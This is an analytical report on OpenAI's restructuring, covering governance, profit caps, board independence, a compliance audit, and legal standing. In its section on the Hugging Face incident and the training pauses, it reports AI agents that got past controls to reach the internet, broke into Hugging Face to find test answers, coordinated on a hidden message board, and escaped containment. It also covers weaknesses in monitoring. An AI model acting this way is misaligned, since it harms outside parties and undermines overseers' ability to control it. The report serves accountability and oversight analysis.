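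It is also unclear how much the phrase "safety and security issues" covers. The agreements include everything the Safety and Security Committee decides but do not otherwise define the phrase. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. If OpenAI considered spending money to defeat a law that would slow its releases, its directors could probably treat the decision as ordinary business and take shareholders' interests into account.

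The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the Group, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. Without this power, managers may treat those thresholds as a guarantee that they can release any model that passes. The memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's safety and security decisions.

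OpenAI must give that contract to California's attorney general but doesn't have to publish it. OpenAI also hasn't published the September 2024 resolution that gives the committee its detailed powers. Outsiders therefore know that the committee can halt a release, but not whether it can stop a model's training, restrict a model's use inside the company, or reject a military contract. The committee's members are part-time directors who depend on managers for information, as the directors who dismissed Altman did.

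Other conditions protect the Foundation's position. The Group needs its written consent before it can:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- agree to a sale of the company or of material assets;
- issue more Class N stock, or, with an exception for certain acquisitions, create other stock that votes on directors;
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N stock for harm.

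The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material reduction in the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general may hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give him a veto, but the notice lets him go to court before a deal closes, when a judge can still stop it fairly easily.

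Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The Group must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which ordinary Delaware PBCs do not have to do. In September 2026, about a month before the first anniversary, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not yet appointed the second director or published a report. Senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet it twice a year.

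OpenAI also agreed to give the Foundation free staff, research and AI models when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides. The Group also adopted OpenAI's charter, which contains an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter "one of the key concessions". But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain thinks it does not legally bind the company.

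California can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. The December 2024 plan contained nothing comparable. Elected officials can now enforce specific promises in addition to using their general authority over charities. But the nonprofit they supervise decides less than it did before 2025, when almost any major decision at OpenAI was an act of the charity's board. A company's board now makes most of those decisions, and the attorneys general can reach them only through the Foundation's powers or the terms of the agreements.

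### What the profit cap would have paid

The caps are where the nonprofit may have lost most. Let V be the total amount that OpenAI ever pays to its owners, and let C be the most that everyone with a capped claim could receive. Assume that capped claims are paid first. Under the cap the nonprofit gets V − C, or nothing if V is below C. As a 26% shareholder it gets 0.26V. The cap pays it more when

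V − C > 0.26V, which means V > C/0.74.

If C were $1 trillion, the crossover would be about $1.35 trillion:

| Total paid to owners (V) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

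So the new arrangement pays the nonprofit more than the old one would have if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, and much less if OpenAI becomes the most valuable company in history. The cap was meant for the second case, to stop a few investors from owning most of the gains if AGI came to do much of the world's work.

The $1 trillion is only an illustration, since OpenAI has not disclosed the real total. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* says that OpenAI negotiated caps separately with each investor, and that by 2021 Altman described the multiple as "single digits now", down from the original 100. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, wrote that every investor's returns had been capped "until recently", which suggests that some of the newest money had no cap. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*,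 cites an earlier estimate by Levine that the caps totaled only about $272 billion. With C at that level, the crossover would be $368 billion, well below the roughly $500 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in October 2025. But Levine had to guess Microsoft's cap, and Mowshowitz thinks the estimate was too low.

The best evidence about a single investor is the 2023 Microsoft memo that projected a return of $92 billion. GeekWire reports that a footnote showed this figure rising by 20% a year from 2025. If all the caps grew that fast and OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime, a C of $1 trillion would become about $2.1 trillion after four years and $15 trillion after fifteen. In that case, the old arrangement was already becoming less valuable to the nonprofit each year, so critics who compare the new deal with a fixed cap may be overstating the loss.

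They have a better argument about uncertainty. In 2025 nobody knew what V would be, and a right to everything above a threshold can be valuable even when the threshold looks distant. Suppose OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of eventually paying out $5 trillion and would otherwise pay out nothing. The average payout would be $500 billion, about OpenAI's valuation at the time and well below the $1.35 trillion crossover. Yet with C at $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $400 billion on average under the cap and only $130 billion as a shareholder. If OpenAI were instead certain to pay out $500 billion, the nonprofit would receive nothing under the cap. Whether the exchange was fair therefore depends on how likely an enormous success was, and OpenAI was telling investors that it was likely enough to justify investing.

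Altman said OpenAI dropped the caps because they suited a world with one dominant AGI company and make less sense with many. Competition does make an enormous payout to any one company less likely. But if the caps were unlikely to matter, investors gained little from removing them, and Lovely asks why OpenAI fought so hard to do it. Investors may have preferred ordinary shares partly because they are easier to value and sell, but they probably also thought OpenAI might reach the caps.

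The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds that level when the warrant expires after fifteen years. Tenfold growth from a $500 billion valuation would bring the company to about $5 trillion. Lovely cites a report that the warrant could then bring in "hundreds of billions of dollars". In the last row of the table, even an extra $900 billion would leave the nonprofit $1.8 trillion short of what it would have received under the cap. OpenAI has not disclosed the formula, so outsiders cannot accurately calculate what the warrant would be worth.

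Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and thinks there is a case for over $500 billion. At the October 2025 valuation, all the other shareholders' stock was worth only about $370 billion, so the higher figure could be right only if OpenAI grows a great deal. The attorneys general accepted the terms. Jennings had hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse them, but her announcement gave no figures. Bonta made his agreement not to object conditional on OpenAI's own representation that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit.

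### Whether OpenAI needed the money on these terms

OpenAI defends the restructuring mainly by arguing that it needed capital. In its May letter to Bonta, it said that GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, that Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI in 2025, and that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because it could not offer them ordinary shares. OpenAI argued that if it could not compete for money, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. The restructuring did release money, as SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, according to Lovely.

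Luigi Zingales, one of the economists behind the theory of amoral drift, replied that a cap of 100 times the investment hardly limits a company's ability to raise funds. Later investors had lower caps, so his argument does not fully answer OpenAI. Mowshowitz argues more precisely that even if new investors would pay only for uncapped shares, OpenAI could have sold them those and left the caps on money it had already received. He also doubts that investors who had bought in at valuations under $200 billion would have demanded refunds from a company valued at $500 billion.

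The need for capital therefore explains the new shares better than it explains the windfall for old investors, which resulted from their bargaining position. Microsoft could withhold its consent, and recent investors had put deadlines into their contracts. The nonprofit had accepted money on the condition that it give up its privileges, and by the deadline it could no longer afford to keep them. The directors had legal control of OpenAI when they agreed to those conditions, but, as in November 2023, that control was not much use against people whose cooperation the company needed.

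OpenAI also argues that the nonprofit now has resources to spend. Under the cap, it might have waited decades and received nothing. Taylor stresses that it has a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical protection against AI's risks. The argument is serious because money for safety research is most useful before the danger appears. By September 2026, the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion.

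The stake also gives the Foundation a reason to want the business to grow quickly. Not For Private Gain raises particular concern about the warrant, which pays only if the share price rises more than tenfold and might bias the Safety and Security Committee toward releasing models. This conflict is not new, since under the old cap the nonprofit received almost nothing without extreme growth and so had an even stronger interest in it. But the Foundation now has a large, visible fortune that rises and falls with the Group's share price, and its directors may one day have to halt a release knowing that the decision will cost the charity billions.

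### A narrower duty and nearly identical boards

Third, OpenAI argues that the nonprofit kept control. Even Mowshowitz, who calls the financial terms theft, is "reasonably happy" with the control rights, having expected much weaker ones. He thinks they matter more than the money if OpenAI respects them. The prohibition on considering profit in safety decisions is stricter than anything an ordinary PBC accepts.

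Critics point out, however, that the old duty required the business to put the mission first in everything, including setting prices, choosing products, lobbying governments and deciding whether to commercialise AGI at all. OpenAI's defenders can fairly answer that this broader duty did little. Altman was already promising to make Microsoft money in 2021, and the nonprofit's directors could not uphold their decision to remove him in 2023. A narrower rule that an attorney general can enforce may achieve more than a broad one that nobody enforces. But the broad duty at least let people challenge a purely commercial decision as a betrayal of the charity, whereas the new structure permits such decisions on most subjects.

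The overlap between the boards is harder to defend. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also became a director of the Group, so the people who are supposed to supervise the company's directors, and replace them if they neglect the mission, are mostly those same directors. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement "to avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success moving together. Before 2025 a single board also oversaw both the charity and the business, but its directors' only duty was to the mission. Now the same people owe the mission their full loyalty as Foundation directors and must balance it against shareholders' interests as Group directors.

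The memorandum requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training in their two sets of duties. The Group's own compliance officer helps provide this training. The memorandum also requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the Group's board decides who qualifies. Lovely notes that the board counted Taylor, D'Angelo and another director, Adebayo Ogunlesi, as independent, although they run businesses that are OpenAI's customers or could benefit from its commercial activity.

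Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued before the deal that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. Robert Weissman, the consumer group's co-president, later called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was more hopeful. He pointed out that directors who sit on both boards still owe a fiduciary duty to the mission as members of the Foundation's board, so an attorney general can pursue them if they ignore it. The attorney general would need to know which role they had acted in and what they had considered. Not For Private Gain therefore calls for the Safety and Security Committee to record its reasons when it makes each important decision, a step the agreements do not explicitly require.

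## Has the OpenAI Foundation used its powers over the company?

The OpenAI Foundation has used its powers at least twice, when its Safety and Security Committee formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and met no resistance. There is much less evidence of how the Foundation supervised the company in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another firm's systems and OpenAI twice paused training.

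### The delays Kolter described

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, well before the restructuring. Taylor was its first chair, Altman was one of its four original members, and it made recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman, as chief executive, therefore helped to oversee his own safety decisions. By November 2025, Kolter was leading a four-person panel that could halt releases. He said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the panel dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues" in widely used AI systems as well as existential dangers.

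Altman or a delegate, not the committee, normally decides whether to release a model. They do so under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed the model and recommended safeguards. The committee can intervene (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) says the committee has "final authority" over releases, but this is accurate only in that it can block a release Altman has approved.

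At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" (quoted in Not For Private Gain). He said the committee had held up models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

The requests for information are a real change from November 2022, when two directors learned of ChatGPT's release from social media. The committee now sees models before the public does, and managers wait until it has the data it wants.

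The two formal requests are harder to judge, because Not For Private Gain could find no details of when or why the committee made them. If they predate October 2025, the committee was not using the powers that the attorneys general secured. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because managers may have deferred to the committee on something that mattered to them, or the committee may have asked for short delays that made little difference to them. It would help to know how long each delay lasted, whether OpenAI had already planned a launch, and most of all whether the model had passed the company's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general gave the committee explicit authority to stop a model that had passed, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has ever done so.

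### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

The hardest test of the Foundation's oversight began with a model that OpenAI never planned to release. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report reveal much about which staff knew what, and when.

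In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and also saw unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and identified the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team found a serious compromise, closed the weaknesses it knew about, and allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. Within a day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of this response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

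OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff did not connect the attack with their own models until 20 July, after another internal alert. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

That first announcement, by OpenAI (2026), contains most of what outsiders know about the committee's role. The committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident, and staff were "regularly briefing" it on new restrictions that slowed research. A week later OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the committee. These statements all concern the period after the discovery. OpenAI's longer account of 26 August does not mention the committee, and Not For Private Gain could not establish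 whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. On 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman to ask when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations. He requested answers within about two weeks.

The committee probably did not know in time. The warnings had not reached the managers who ran the incident response in early July, so they are unlikely to have reached part-time directors several levels above them. The incident therefore looks more like a failure to get warnings to anyone with enough authority than a board putting profit ahead of safety. But the committee's job includes reviewing the company's safety processes, and one of the gaps was in a process. OpenAI did not run its monitoring systems, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, on these tests. It estimates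 that the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Directors could have found this gap by asking which tests the monitors covered, even without knowing about any particular incident.

The committee's clearest power, over releases, was also of little use here because OpenAI had no plans to release the model responsible. The committee oversees model development too, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee can stop an internal test.

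The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September fell much more clearly within its authority. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Blumenthal's letter points out that, only weeks after a failure of monitoring, OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models. He suspects that the company was putting performance and profit first. If the Group's directors did so, they breached the rule that they may consider only the mission in safety decisions. They may instead have concluded that Astra's stronger safeguards made up for its being harder to monitor. The committee's reasons would help to show which is true, but the agreements do not require it to publish them.

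### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI held back its own work several times in 2026, and each time someone other than the committee publicly explained the decision.

| Decision | Reason given | Who accounted for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, announced in June | A request from the Trump administration | Altman, speaking to staff |
| Two-week pause in part of training, announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | The company |
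| Pause in training and testing the most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model had reached the internet | The company |
| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced on 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns | The head of safety systems |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the Foundation nor its committee. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects the pause with the Preparedness Framework, which had committed the company to stop developing a model that reached the Critical level until it had better safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*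 (2026), the company had concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that level for Astra. So the pause followed from a policy the company had written for itself. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause activity within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they could show the alert was false. The company announced the pause on 25 September, the same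 day it disclosed other incidents involving federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

Three days later OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the security concerns to the company's researchers.

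OpenAI set out new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also argue from evidence that a model is safe, and a review must take place before the model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These rules address the technical failure of September and, like the pauses, are the company's own measures.

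The evidence therefore suggests that management ordered both pauses. The committee may have pressed for them in private, but a pause that managers choose does not test the Foundation's power over them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Altman and the head of Anthropic were already calling for a slowdown, and that the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter about "pacing" their work. A company with an ordinary board and a chief executive who agreed with Altman might have done the same. The Foundation's powers would matter if Altman changed his mind, or if he and the committee disagreed about when it was safe to restart.

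The US government was the only outsider that visibly held back an OpenAI model. SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026) reports that the company gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first because the administration asked it to.

### How independent the Foundation is

The Foundation's board had ten members in early September 2026, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. This overlap is also a problem for Kolter's committee, whose other three members in November 2025 sat on both boards and owed duties to the business as well as the Foundation.

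In July, on the day it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that two more directors would join both its boards. They were David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. OpenAI features both banks on its website as customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, the appointments brought the number of directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market to six out of ten. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major customer through its chatbot service Poe. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and Altman has investments in companies that supply or work with OpenAI.

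A customer's interests differ from an investor's. A bank that relies on OpenAI's models has good reason to want them to be secure, and its chief executive may understand operational risk better than most AI researchers. But a director who runs such a bank also wants the next model on time and on good terms, and may not want to antagonise a supplier. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar who specialises in nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that when the same people sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

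The appointment of Paul Christiano in September was a substantial improvement. Christiano once worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and had been a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as a director of the company too, but according to the Foundation's notice he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. To meet a condition set by the attorneys general, OpenAI still needed a second director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's by late October. Christiano appears to meet that condition several weeks early.

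He is also an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a compliant overseer. Jordan News reports that he warned AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that he thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. As an observer he can hear what the Group's directors hear, and as a committee member he can help to stop a release. On the full Foundation board, however, he and Kolter would lose a vote nine to two if every director who also sits on the company's board opposed them. A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, so the committee's independence partly depends on colleagues who have duties to the business.

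The committee also seems to lack staff. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and it still had no chief executive in September. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but found no public evidence that anyone's job was to help it supervise the company. That leaves the committee as dependent on managers as the old board was. Fixing this would be cheap, since twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost 2% of what the Foundation planned to spend in its first year of grantmaking.

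Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see supervision as work that needs its own staff. A lawyer at the Musk trial asked him whether the nonprofit employed anyone to do AI safety research. He replied that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". This was accurate about research, which nobody expects the foundation to duplicate. But the attorneys general allowed the restructuring on the understanding that the nonprofit would also check whether the company was ensuring safety. Taylor's description fits the December 2024 plan, which would have reduced the nonprofit to a charity, better than it fits the agreement he accepted ten months later.

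### The September 2026 compliance audit

Most of these complaints come from an audit of the restructuring agreements that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, two advocacy groups, published under the name Not For Private Gain. They are critics of OpenAI who regard the restructuring as "a major loss for the public", and they had only public information to work from. They rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments:

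| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its Class N stock; the committee can delay models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and other users |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
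| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest rules and committees of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second Foundation-only director; the annual report |

In the audit, the critics could confirm only a quarter of OpenAI's commitments from public evidence. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that they saw no sign of a breach. This is a poor result for disclosure, but it does not prove that OpenAI broke any of its promises. The attorneys general can see more because they meet the company and the Foundation regularly, but they do not publish what they learn.

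The critics' case is weakest on the rule about safety decisions. They cite the Hugging Face incident as a reason to doubt that OpenAI follows the rule, but the rule binds the Group's directors, and on-call staff let the test continue in June. A bad safety decision is also not evidence that anyone was considering profit.

They are more persuasive about the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, although it calls for a review at least once a year, and it does not reflect the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had also planned to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it before they were ready, and the company had to work them out as it went along. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower policy to comply with a California law, SB 53, which lets the state fine developers up to $1 million for each violation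 of their own safety frameworks. Only the older policy contains the promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level, which was the reason for the August pause. California may therefore be unable to fine OpenAI for breaking that promise.

OpenAI has answered parts of this criticism in its accounts of the summer. It accepts that the Hugging Face incident "should never have occurred" and that it should have responded faster to early signs. It says it had switched off some safeguards because the tests were meant to measure what its models could do without them. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it is revising the Preparedness Framework. It also let METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, investigate the models' behaviour. Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, objected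 that OpenAI had set the terms and supplied data from only one week.

In November, OpenAI began placing assessors from METR and three other organisations inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They could give the committee some of the expertise it lacks, as long as their findings reach it directly.

When the audit appeared, OpenAI had not yet published its first annual report on its progress towards the mission, which was due in late October. The critics want the report to define "safety and security", list the occasions when the committee has used its authority, and explain what it heard about each incident. They also want to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The agreements require only that the report demonstrate progress towards the mission. OpenAI could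 probably meet that requirement by describing its products and the Foundation's grants, which would leave the public no better informed about the committee.

### Grants and a future share offering

The Foundation has been more open about its philanthropy. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, protection against AI's risks, and support for communities. It put OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba in charge of the work on AI's risks and hired the grantmaker Jacob Trefethen to lead the work on disease.

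The $1 billion in grants the Foundation plans is large for a new foundation but small relative to its wealth. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, when it raised $122 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's holding fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. The planned grants are about 0.5% of that. US law requires private foundations, a different type of charity, to pay out 5% a year, which would be $9.5 billion here. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has committed.

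The Foundation has good reasons to spend slowly at first. Most of its wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded, and it needs staff who can judge proposals. But OpenAI defended the restructuring partly by arguing that it would give the nonprofit money before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, and Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the Foundation will have spent very little of its wealth in the period when the money was supposed to be most useful.

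The critics also worry that the Foundation will pay for things the company would otherwise have bought. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to contribute as companies. OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, which would involve a much larger sum than the RAISE US partnership. OpenAI has not said whose shares it would use. If they all came from the Foundation, it would lose about a fifth of its holding, while other shareholders would lose nothing.

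Altman told staff in June that he was leaning towards a public share offering in 2027, and in August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 "or sooner". An offering would let the Foundation sell shares more easily and pay for more grants. It would not by itself take away the Foundation's Class N stock, but new shares would dilute the Foundation's ordinary holding, making it easier for other shareholders to remove a director.

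Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers over directors, and the committee's contractual right to approve safety decisions, would survive a public offering. Investors will want to know too, because a committee that can halt a product may cost them money. OpenAI would have to describe such risks in its prospectus and might have to publish the contract, which would let outsiders read for the first time exactly what the committee can stop.

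## Who can go to court when a lab departs from its public purpose?

If the OpenAI Foundation's directors did not use their safety powers, very few people could ask a judge to intervene. Courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, the right to bring that claim. Who has standing depends on an organization's legal form. The Foundation is a charity, OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust.

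| Possible enforcer | Charity | PBC | Anthropic's purpose trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | No | No | No |
| Donors | In California, if they attached terms to a gift | Has none | Has none |
| Shareholders | Has none | With a large enough holding | With a large enough holding, kept long enough |
| Directors or trustees | While in office | Only with a large enough holding | Probably, against fellow trustees |
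| State attorney general | Yes | Not over the balancing duty | Probably only if a court found its purpose charitable |

### Members of the public

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court allowed a few others to sue, such as a charity's own trustees, but still sought to protect charities from "harassing litigation" by the general public. Federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers traced this history in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a ruling in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The court's concern applies to OpenAI because its mission covers all of humanity. If every beneficiary could sue, it would have eight billion possible plaintiffs, including the owners of every rival lab. But the rule also prevents the people the mission is meant to serve from enforcing it themselves.

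PBC law also gives the public no right to sue to enforce a company's purpose. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*), directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects, but they owe those people no duty. Someone injured by an AI model may still sue for compensation under ordinary law, but cannot ask the court to make the company follow its stated purpose.

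Outsiders can still petition an attorney general, as a coalition of nonprofits did over OpenAI in April 2025, or file a friend-of-the-court brief in someone else's case. The advocacy group Encode Justice and Delaware's attorney general both filed such briefs in Musk's lawsuit, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*.

### Shareholders and directors of a PBC

Section 365 protects directors' decisions about how to balance profit, the people affected and the public benefit. A decision satisfies their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in it, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's directors read a worrying safety report and release the model anyway, because a delay would cost $2 billion. A judge would uphold either that choice or a decision to wait, as long as a sensible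 person could have made it. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a personal interest, even if the shares are worth a fortune.

The section also limits what a successful plaintiff could win. Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. A court might therefore block or reverse a decision, but it would probably not make the directors pay damages.

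Section 367 determines who can bring the case. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company trades on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. Open Casebook points out that ordinary Delaware corporations have no such minimum for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so a holder of one share can bring one. The version in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits. Since 2020 the threshold has applied to every type of action over the balance, so smaller shareholders cannot avoid it by suing in their own names. A dissenting director who owns no stock cannot sue over the balance either.

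The exception for listed companies makes a large difference to Anthropic. According to the Associated Press, it sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026 and was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Two percent of that is $35 billion, which only the largest investors could hold. But $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at $83, or about 0.0001% of the company. A pension fund could easily own that many, and so could 241 people together if each had 100 shares.

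Going public therefore let thousands of investors bring a claim that only a handful could bring before. But Delaware generally requires plaintiffs in a derivative suit to have owned stock when the directors acted, so campaigners could not wait for a scandal before buying stock.

OpenAI Group is not yet listed, so its shareholders need the full 2% to sue, or about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation of March 2026. The Foundation and Microsoft hold that much, and few others can. Of those shareholders, only the Foundation has directors with a duty to the mission, and nearly all of them also sit on the Group's board, so they would be suing themselves. The rule that the Group's directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions might be easier to enforce. It comes from the company's charter instead of section 365, so the 2% threshold may not apply to a suit over it, though a court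 would have to decide that.

Shareholders could also have trouble finding evidence. At least every two years, a PBC must send them a statement of its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and how well it has met the objectives. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, and the law does not require the PBC to publish the statement.

Section 367 does not favour the public purpose. A shareholder may sue directors for neglecting either humanity or profits, and someone with $2 million at stake has a more obvious reason to sue over profits. Section 365 protects directors equally in both cases, whether they were too cautious for an investor or too reckless for a campaigner.

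### How a company stops being a PBC

A company can also drop its public purpose altogether. The heading of section 363, preserved in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), indicates that the section used to set special voting requirements for this. Leaving PBC status took the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock until Delaware removed that requirement in 2020. A PBC can now leave through the normal process for amending a charter, which takes a board proposal and the votes of a majority of the voting stock, unless its charter requires more.

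The change was meant to reassure companies and investors who might hesitate to adopt a status they could hardly escape. It also means that PBC status alone gives the public little protection if the board and a majority of shareholders agree to abandon it. But OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission, and at Anthropic a proposal to abandon PBC status would have to come from a board on which the trust can elect most of the members.

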